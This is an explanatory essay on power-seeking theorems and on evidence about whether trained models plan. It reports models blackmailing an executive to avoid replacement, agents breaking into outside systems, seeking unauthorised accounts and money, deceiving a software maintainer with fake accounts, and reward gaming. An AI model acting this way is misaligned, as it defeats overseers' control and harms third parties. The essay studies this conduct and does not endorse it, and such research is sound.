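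The rewards don't have to be random. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Six of these give shutdown the highest value, and the other 18 make staying on optimal. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues proved a weaker result that covers far more environments. As long as the agent has somewhere else it could stay, the assignments that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour avoiding it.

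"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. It only conjectures that these agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and it has no formal account of when seeking power in its sense disempowers anyone else. Optimal agents also don't always seek power. In one of the paper's environments, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3, and moving to the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

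The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't strictly require an explicit planner. An optimal policy could be an enormous table listing the right action for every state. But the table would have to be right even in situations that never came up in training, and a learned policy isn't guaranteed to be.

### When training favours some rewards

The figure of three quarters gives every assignment of rewards the same weight. Developers choose rewards on purpose, and training may make some goals far likelier than others. Suppose each of the six assignments that favour shutdown is $k$ times as likely as each of the other 18. Staying on is then optimal with probability

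$$\frac{18}{18+6k} = \frac{3}{3+k}$$

| How likely each shutdown-favouring assignment is, compared with each of the others | Chance that staying on is optimal |
|---|---|
| One ninth as likely | 96% |
| Equally likely | 75% |
| 3 times as likely | 50% |
| 27 times as likely | 10% |
| 297 times as likely | 1% |

With 3,000 other final states instead of three, $k$ would have to be 3,000 just to reach 50%. So the number of other final states matters a great deal if training pushes the model only mildly towards accepting shutdown, and very little if the push is strong. The theorem doesn't determine how strong the push is, or even whether it is towards shutdown or against it. Developers can train a model to stop when told, but long tasks that give reward only on completion discourage stopping.

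Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering and needs its own evidence.

### Retargetable systems

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any system whose choices depend on parameters and examines whether rearranging those parameters would redirect the system to different outcomes.

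Their example is a simplified Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once to a ghost or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The player values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible orders. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four. Swapping death's value with either fruit's turns any order in which death is best into one in which that fruit is best.

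In general, a system is *$n$-retargetable* from one set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if every parameter setting that makes $A$ likelier has $n$ rearrangements that make $B$ likelier, and no two of the original settings share any of these rearrangements. Counting then shows that, among the rearrangements of any setting, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the Pac-Man case $n$ is 2, and in the four-state example it is 3.

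The theorem can apply to a system that doesn't predict or want anything. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6, dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. The rule is retargetable, so it survives under most settings. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always dies, because that rule isn't retargetable. The argument no longer needs a planner, but its conclusion is weaker. Calling the number rule "power-seeking" means only that it survives for five of the six numbers. Nobody would expect it to resist being switched off in a way its numbers didn't cover.

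For trained systems, the parameter is the reward function that developers give to the training process. The process is retargetable if a different reward would produce a policy that brings about a different outcome. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning method, couldn't train a policy to leave the first room under any of the rewards they considered. A later method, Go-Explore, explores well enough that changing the reward changes where the agent ends up. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will be more retargetable. They thought agents of 2022 were safe in this respect because those agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to avoid shutdown, but this reason weakens as agents improve.

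They explicitly present the step from retargetable training to a dangerous policy as speculative. They suppose that a highly capable agent may optimise internally represented goals, and that different rewards would instil different goals. They also accept that their results aren't worrying if the system is aligned, or if changing its parameters changes its immediate actions but not the final outcome.

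### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar respond to the complaint that nobody draws an agent's goal from all possible goals. They borrow the idea of a learned goal from Ngo and colleagues and simplify it to a reward function inside the agent, which may differ from the one used in training. They then consider only the *training-compatible goal set*, which is the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For the CoinRun agent, this set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

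Their argument concerns an agent that meets a new situation with a shutdown option:

1. Take any training-compatible goal under which shutting down is best.
2. Swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of another new state to which the agent could keep returning.
3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the altered goal still fits everything it did there.
4. Under the altered goal, the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so it avoids shutdown.
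5. If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

This result arises partly because the model counts the shutdown state's reward only once. Suppose the agent can move straight to any of three new states and remain there, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Remaining in a state forever is then worth ten times its reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for about one goal in 4,000. If they are between −1 and 0, shutdown is best for about 86% of goals, because one bad reward is better than an endless series of them. Krakovna and Kramar rule out the second case by assuming that no reward is negative.

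Most of the assumptions fit language models poorly:

| Assumption | Theorem that uses it | Whether a language model plausibly meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally. | Turner and colleagues | No. Even very capable models make mistakes. |
| The agent sees the full state of a finite world. | Turner and colleagues | No. A model sees only the text it receives. |
| The distant future matters almost as much as the present. | Turner and colleagues, for shutdown; Krakovna and Kramar | Unknown. A goal that ends with the task doesn't meet it. |
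| A different training reward would lead to different final outcomes. | Turner and Tadepalli | Largely, for tasks that developers can train. It is less clear for outcomes that require resisting people. |
| The agent has learned a goal that works like a reward function. | Krakovna and Kramar | Disputed. Its goals may come from each user's request. |
| Every goal that fits the training is equally likely. | Krakovna and Kramar | Probably not, because networks generalise in systematic ways. |
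| No reward is negative. | Krakovna and Kramar | There is no particular reason to expect this. |
| The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. | Krakovna and Kramar | Rarely. An agent can usually return to familiar work. |

Krakovna and Kramar list these as their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. The most important is equal likelihood, which treats an agent's rewards in new states as unrelated to what it learned in old ones. Belrose and Pope's addition example counts against this assumption, since a network that learned this way would get most new sums wrong. The theorem can be useful even if the assumption isn't exactly right, but a model trained to accept shutdown in many settings would probably keep some of that tendency in new ones.

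### Thorstad's objections to counting

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the risk argument needs agents that seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, whereas the theorems concern agents that keep their options open or avoid shutdown. By Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent that wants to help people also seeks power, because it wants to be well placed to help them.

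Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests the theorem's counting argument with a case called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, entering Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions. In the four-state example, replacing shutdown with nine dreaming states gives 12 final states, and staying awake is optimal for a quarter of reward functions.

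A defender can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy fix. Or the defender can answer that a sensible agent would see the dreaming states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it drops the assumption that each state's reward can vary freely, which the count depends on. Predicting what the agent will do then requires knowing which differences it cares about. An agent with goals in the outside world probably does distinguish more outcomes when it stays on, but this is a claim about its goals, which the theorem was supposed not to need.

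Thorstad also gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. As in the four-state example, three quarters of the ways to rearrange these values favour a crime. But the person's upbringing and moral learning never made the rearranged values likely, which means that $k$ in the earlier formula is very large, so nobody would conclude that this person is lucky not to be a criminal.

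Thorstad thinks that language models are also unlikely to end up with rearranged values, because they understand morality well. GPT-4o was asked to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands morality, but weaker evidence that morality motivates it. Ngo and colleagues had already allowed that a model could know what people want and still pursue something else. The 2024 paper distinguishes understanding from motivation and replies that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that models would have the motivation to cause it. This is a fair criticism of the theorems, which don't describe how training shapes motives. For the same reason, the theorems can't be used to show that trained systems are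 safe.

### What random desires favour

Even if goals were random, the resulting tendencies might be less alarming than Bostrom suggested. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* applies decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires. Such agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their desires. According to Thorstad's summary of the work, they are also biased towards choices that preserve their options.

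These biases can be small. Suppose an agent can choose A, B, or a coin flip between C and D, and values each of the four outcomes at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin flip's value is the average of two of these numbers, so it is less often extreme. The coin flip is the best choice for about 29% of such agents, compared with 33% if there were no bias.

Gallow also argues that disempowering people might not preserve an agent's options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. That would be a loss for an agent that wants trade or conversation, but may not be for one that wants steel.

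Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches the more moderate conclusion that the claim that power is useful for most goals has at least some truth, but may be of limited use in predicting what agents do. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could get near-absolute power, so its predictions are weakest for today's systems and could become stronger as systems gain capabilities and authority.

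### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Bostrom's list of convergent subgoals includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, and deceptive alignment depends on a policy doing this. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. It requires only that the agent take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning the goal doesn't violate this requirement.

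Suppose a machine expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and 5 if it lets someone change the goal to staples. If it accepts the change and then makes staples, it takes the right means to its new goal and never neglects a goal it still holds. A commenter on LessWrong replied that this seems to be a debate over words, because the agents to fear want their outcome the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder.

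The reply is convincing for explicit planners. An explicit planner scores both futures with its present utility function, gets 100 and 5, and refuses the change because of how it was built, whether or not rationality requires it. But the objection does matter for learned policies. If rationality alone doesn't require an agent to protect its goals, a language model could become more rational without protecting them. To protect them, it would also have to foresee the change, judge it by its present goals, and care enough about the outcome to act.

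### Turner's later view

Turner has since become one of the sharper critics of how people use these results, and has accepted a critic's point that thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided. For example, the best possible brain for leaving descendants might contain vast knowledge from birth, but we would learn nothing from this about what people actually do. Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting, but regrets spending thousands of hours proving them while influenced by the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers.

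In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner sees no good evidence or argument that future language models would threaten humanity's existence without someone prompting them towards a large-scale task. Turner worries instead about people building agents from these models and instructing them to complete large projects, about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and about misuse by governments. When an agent is given a large project, its long-term goal comes from a person's instructions, so the danger doesn't depend on how many possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

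## What tests of trained models show

Researchers have looked inside networks and watched agents at work to test whether a trained network plans and whether a language-model agent behaves as a planner would, because mathematics can't settle either question.

If a trained model is an explicit planner, changing what it predicts should change what it does, and it should take useful steps that nobody rewarded. If it follows a learned policy, it may keep acting the same way when the consequences change, as the heavily trained rats kept pressing their lever. Some results fit both accounts, because training can reinforce planning itself.

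### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box sits on a target. Researchers often use the game to study planning because the player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible.

In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues built an agent with no planning step or world model. Its flexible network ran several rounds of computation before each move, and it had to learn any planning through ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents of this kind play Sokoban very well, and they solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for a few steps first. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in a retrained version, this benefit appeared within 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium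 ones.

Improving with extra time is only weak evidence of planning, since a set of learned rules might also give better answers when it runs for longer. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of an agent of the same design after 250 million steps of training. To count as a planner in their study, the agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

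The first experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether and from which side the agent would next step onto it. Another predicted whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square and had 160 adjustable weights, so it had little capacity to work out the agent's future moves itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly.

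Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows that shows the agent's intended route. Bush and colleagues watched this map change while the agent computed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes dropped an obvious route that turned out to be blocked. When they held the agent still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

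The researchers then edited the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probes' learned patterns to its activity to mark the short route as never used and point the agent towards the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of the same size.

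| Layer edited | Agent takes its long path: learned pattern | Random pattern | Agent pushes box the long way: learned pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot between patterns. But the gap is still large, especially in the third layer.

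This result fits both accounts. Training alone produced the behaviour, and changing the agent's plan changes what it does, as the planner account requires. The result is the best evidence so far against the claim that a network plans only if someone writes a planner into it.

Bush and colleagues didn't quite find a mesa-optimiser in the strict sense, because they found plans in the network but no objective function that scores them. Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans also comes from examples, not from a measured rate. The setup makes it easy for planning to develop, because Sokoban punishes players who don't plan and the network's memory is laid out as a grid, like the board. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a Pac-Man game and in a plainer network, but they say that nobody knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Path Channels and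 Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) extends this work with a mechanistic description of planning in the same kind of network.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming couplet by looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues expected this when they studied the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced its computation with a stand-in network made of 30 million *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable idea, and checked their findings by editing the original model.

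"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes tests of how a model writes rhyming couplets. In the main example, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different middle for the line so that it could end on "habit". The same kind of edit at any other point had no effect on the final word. The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

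This again fits both accounts. The model picks an end point and chooses words that lead up to it, and it learned to do this without any planning step in its program. But it plans only a few words ahead, and the outcome it plans for is part of its own text. The experiment doesn't test whether the model predicts how people or machines will respond to its actions.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the rest or the model often writes without planning ahead. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples come from these successes.

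They also asked the model to add 36 and 59 and explain how it had done so. It described the school method of carrying the one, but internally it had estimated the rough size of the sum while a separate pathway looked up the last digit. A model's written account of its reasoning can therefore be wrong even when the model has no reason to conceal it, which matters for interpreting the agent tests below.

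### What a general agent must have learned

Sokoban levels and couplets are particular cases. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is competent at enough goals must have learned a world model, however it was built or trained. The theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
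- The agent sees the full state, takes a goal as an input, and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- The goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, with $n$ greater than 1, or a choice between such sequences.
- For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

Under these conditions, anyone who can query the policy can work out the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

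$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Suppose we tell a delivery van to make 100 trips on route A and achieve either "more than $r$ successes" or "at most $r$ successes". If it pursues "more than" at every $r$ up to 89 and switches at 90, its choices show that a trip succeeds about 90% of the time.

For an event with probability 0.5, a perfect agent that handles 51 subgoals gives an error of at most 0.1 in the estimated probability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one gives the same bound if it handles 501. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If $P$ is 0.01, the perfect agent's bound with 51 subgoals is 0.02, twice the probability itself. A very capable agent could therefore still have a poor model of rare events, which for many agents include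 being switched off.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they see only in part. The extended theorem fits language models more closely, although no method can recover probabilities that don't affect what the agent observes.

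The theorem is consistent with both accounts. It weakens the idea that a very general agent could rely on habits that contain no predictions. But as Richens and colleagues point out, it proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The planner picture predicts that an agent with a goal will try to prevent its own replacement if it can. Anthropic tested this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It placed 16 leading models, from several developers, in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails without approval.

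In the best-known scenario, the emails reveal that the company will soon replace the model and that the person responsible for the replacement is having an affair. Nobody asks the model to threaten anyone. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The programmer Simon Willison notes that an earlier version of this scenario appeared in the report Anthropic published with Claude 4.

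The models often wrote out their reasoning, including how much time they had and what leverage the affair gave them. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. This appears to be the same calculation that leads an agent to disable its off switch in the early literature, except that the models used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

A learned policy could produce the same emails by continuing a familiar kind of story from its training text, in which a threatened machine discovers a compromising secret. One variant of the test helps to separate the explanations. The researchers told models that the replacement would pursue exactly the same goal, and many still resorted to blackmail. A planner that valued only its assigned goal would have had little to gain. Those models either valued their own survival, which nobody had assigned to them as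 a goal, or were continuing a pattern.

Anthropic acknowledged that the setting was contrived. The researchers had closed off the harmless ways of succeeding and had put the affair and the replacement close together in a short set of emails. Anthropic also said it knew of no case of this behavior in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55%) than when it wrote that it was in a test (7%).

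The objection is right about the rates, which are almost no evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would blackmail someone. It does less to weaken the narrower finding that models which normally refuse harmful requests will sometimes choose harm unprompted to avoid replacement. That finding fits both accounts. The written reasoning looks like planning, but the result from the shared-goal variant fits a learned pattern better.

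### Agents on the real internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. All four happened during security exercises in which the models ran into obstacles that nobody had staged. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's machines and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

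In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. To publish it, the model looked for accounts, a phone number and money that it had not been given. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the model sought resources because its task seemed to require them. It also kept working towards a distant result through many failed attempts, which would be hard for a policy that merely repeated trained responses.

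In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps.

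Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When signs of a real system appeared just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. When a message said explicitly that the host was on the public internet, the model always dropped that route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

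A planner that cared only about the hidden data would also ignore signs that its target was real. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how recently the model had seen the reminder. The results do not fit this kind of planner well.

| Model's own turns since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
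| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

If a planner valued staying in scope, it would still value it three turns later; otherwise, it would have had no reason to stop. A learned policy that responds mainly to the latest text and its own recent behaviour would produce roughly this decline. Anthropic calls it a "momentum effect" and saw it in the other two cases it studied closely.

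One of those cases involved an unreleased research model, which broke into an outside system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic replayed that moment many times, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 20 stretches about 68% of the time, since $1 - 0.945^{20} \approx 0.68$. If instead something stable kept it going, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. This is the distinction Hägele and colleagues drew between erratic and consistent error.

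The research model also gave up readily, whereas the paperclip maximiser would have kept looking for its target. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target.

In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempts at concealment, no coordination between agents, and no goals beyond the assigned task. This counts against the stronger predictions of the planner picture, in which an agent protects a lasting goal from its overseers. The evidence isn't decisive, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hide. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

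Overall, the incidents fit the learned-policy account better, although the models did plan within each task. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Anthropic used language models to classify most of the answers.

### Later findings about Mythos 5

A separate case from July 2026 looks worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5 on a similar exercise, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the behaviour as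 severe overreach and dishonesty.

So the September finding of no concealment doesn't show that the model is honest in general. The model deceived an outsider because deception was useful for its task, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker deceives people, but its goal was still only to finish the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies. These experiments don't distinguish a planner with no concern for bystanders from a policy whose stated predictions have little influence on its actions, because both would act this way.

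The clearest evidence for the learned-policy account comes from changes in training. Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, including ones that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning, and a version with more of this kind of training averaged about 2.8. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, eight ordinary Claude models never carried out the attack, but a variant that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs. The variant's behaviour changed in a situation unlike its training, even though nobody had given it a new long-term goal.

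Newer models also do better. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix these particular failures. But Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents will increasingly pursue assigned goals in ways their operators didn't foresee, and that nobody yet knows how to get rid of the problem.

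The drop from 80% to 30% somewhat supports Anthropic's view, but the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

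## Whether later systems will be planners again

Today's language models plan within a task but show little sign of a goal that outlasts it. Some defenders of the classic argument accept this but say the argument was always about more capable systems that nobody has built yet. They expect these systems to be planners, either because developers will switch to a different design or because they will train language models until they become planners.

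### The kind of system the argument describes

The online essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) gives a full version of this view. It starts by noting that people can model the world, plot in private and steer events towards what they want, and have often been bitter enemies over small differences in values. It takes the classic argument to be about anything that has these abilities to a greater degree than people and has different values. On this reading, the argument doesn't cover a language model that responds by something like reflex, so the model's good behaviour is very weak evidence about the systems the argument does cover.

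This reply accepts the sceptics' evidence and uses it against them. The author argues that if language models can't plot, they also can't do what plotting makes possible, such as inventing a whole new field of science. AI companies are trying to remove that limit. The author worries that a researcher might correctly conclude that current models are safe, then change the design slightly to fix a weakness without noticing that the weakness was what made them safe.

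A system that reshapes the world by choosing actions for their effects is a planner by definition, so the classic argument applies to it. It is much less clear that a system must be a planner to be very powerful. One commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development while being unable to do serious consequentialist reasoning in a single pass through the network. Such a system would have to plan in written text, which people might be able to read.

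The author also predicted that language models of the 2023 kind would never make stellar scientific discoveries, however large they grew. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. A defender of the prediction can reply that solving a problem is different from founding a new field, or that heavier reinforcement learning has made newer models a different kind of system from those the prediction covered. But anyone who gives the second reply should also expect the newer models to be starting to plot.

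### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted", and the online *Resources for Chapter 2* describe modern AIs as unlike traditional handcrafted software. Yudkowsky and Soares do not picture a programmer writing a utility function. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that they still conclude that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

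Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a grown network comes to want things by becoming good at hard tasks. In a passage quoted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, they say tenacity is better thought of as a property of winning moves than of a mind. For example, any chess program that plays well will look as if it wants to protect its queen, however it picks its moves. The reviewer objects that words like "wants" and "go hard" lead readers to imagine emotions. This is a fair complaint about the vocabulary, but it doesn't refute the point about winning moves.

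That point doesn't depend on an explicit planner, but it does assume that gathering resources and resisting people help an agent succeed at real tasks. This is true of only some tasks. An agent asked to book a train can succeed without doing either, but an agent asked to make a company dominate its industry for decades might well do better if nobody could switch it off.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope. Soares answered with the book's analogy to human evolution, which he takes as a warning that a system may come to want something other than what its training selected for. He added that people tend to die as a side effect if an AI doesn't care about them and uses the world's resources for its own ends. Turner used the same analogy to argue that training on reward needn't produce a desire for reward.

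### Byrnes on imitation and consequentialism

The researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with about 90% of the book, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he says more about why current models are mild. He works on the safety of "brain-like" AI, a kind of system nobody has built, which would learn by reinforcement learning and plan with a world model. He set out his argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence:

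1. An AI that runs innovative companies for years, or invents new scientific paradigms, does things that random actions would almost never achieve. Something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Under *consequentialism*, the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. Under *imitative learning*, it predicts what a skilled person would do and does that.
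3. Language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and human-like kindness comes along with the human skills.
4. Imitation can't carry a system far beyond what people have already written down.
5. So superintelligence will have to come from consequentialism, either in a new kind of system or in language models altered to rely on it.
6. Consequentialist systems are ruthless unless their designers find a way to prevent it, and nobody has yet.

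Byrnes explains the last step by describing how optimisation distorts innocent-sounding objectives. "It's good if the human is happy" turns into maximising the probability that the human is happy, and forcibly drugging the human would do that. "It's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". He points out that people who built game-playing agents in the 2010s saw this kind of distortion all the time. One program, for example, avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

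In his account, imitation is different because of how a system uses its observations. Someone with no social instincts who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that queuing is possible and leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want ice cream. Pretraining doesn't depend on any such desire. When the next letter in the training text is "a", training directly makes the language model more likely to write "a" there. A model trained on a great deal of text showing ordinary decency will therefore produce decent behaviour without needing a motive.

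The fourth step is the most doubtful. Byrnes defends it with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position invented language, science and industry. He thinks current language models would make no progress, because they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and errors would accumulate unless they kept ideas based on their results. Over the centuries, this selection would dilute what the models had learned from human text.

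A commenter replied that people use consequentialist reasoning to invent things and are mostly not ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people might copy the whole process, including their social instincts. Byrnes answered that models are good at imitating "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but bad at imitating how Joe changes in between. That may be right about current models, but developers are working on this missing skill. The dilution argument is also much stronger for a thousand years in isolation than for a month-long project that starts from a model trained on human text.

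### What reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has added

Byrnes's claim that nearly all of training's contribution comes from imitation depends on how one measures that contribution. In an example Byrnes acknowledges is invented, a model has to produce a difficult proof. Training raises the chance of a correct answer in stages, and the gain at each stage can be counted in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance.

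| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | $10^{-50}$ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After reinforcement learning on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

By these numbers, pretraining supplies 95% of the bits, less than the 99% he claims. But most of the 156 bits go into getting the system to write mathematics instead of noise. Anyone choosing between two finished models would care far more about the bits in the last two rows, which turn a system that almost never succeeds into one that often does.

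A few bits may also be enough to change a model's character. Five bits can pick out one behaviour from 32. A model that gets stuck on a task has only a handful of broad options, such as admitting failure, asking for help or faking the result, so the last stage could easily determine which it takes.

Byrnes allows for this in a diagram that sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn treacherous given the opportunity, and incoherent or unpleasant behaviour. Training on human feedback removes most of the third kind but doesn't distinguish between the first two, so their ratio stays the same. Training on checkable tasks rewards success by any means, and he expects it to favour the treacherous kind.

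Suppose lasting niceness starts out 24 times as common as treachery, and each round of training on checkable tasks multiplies the ratio of treachery to niceness by 1.5. Treachery becomes more common after 8 rounds, or after 34 if the multiplier is only 1.1. Byrnes calls this an exchange rate between competence and safety, and he doesn't know whether developers can get it down to zero. Even a small rate would eventually cause trouble unless some other part of training counteracts it.

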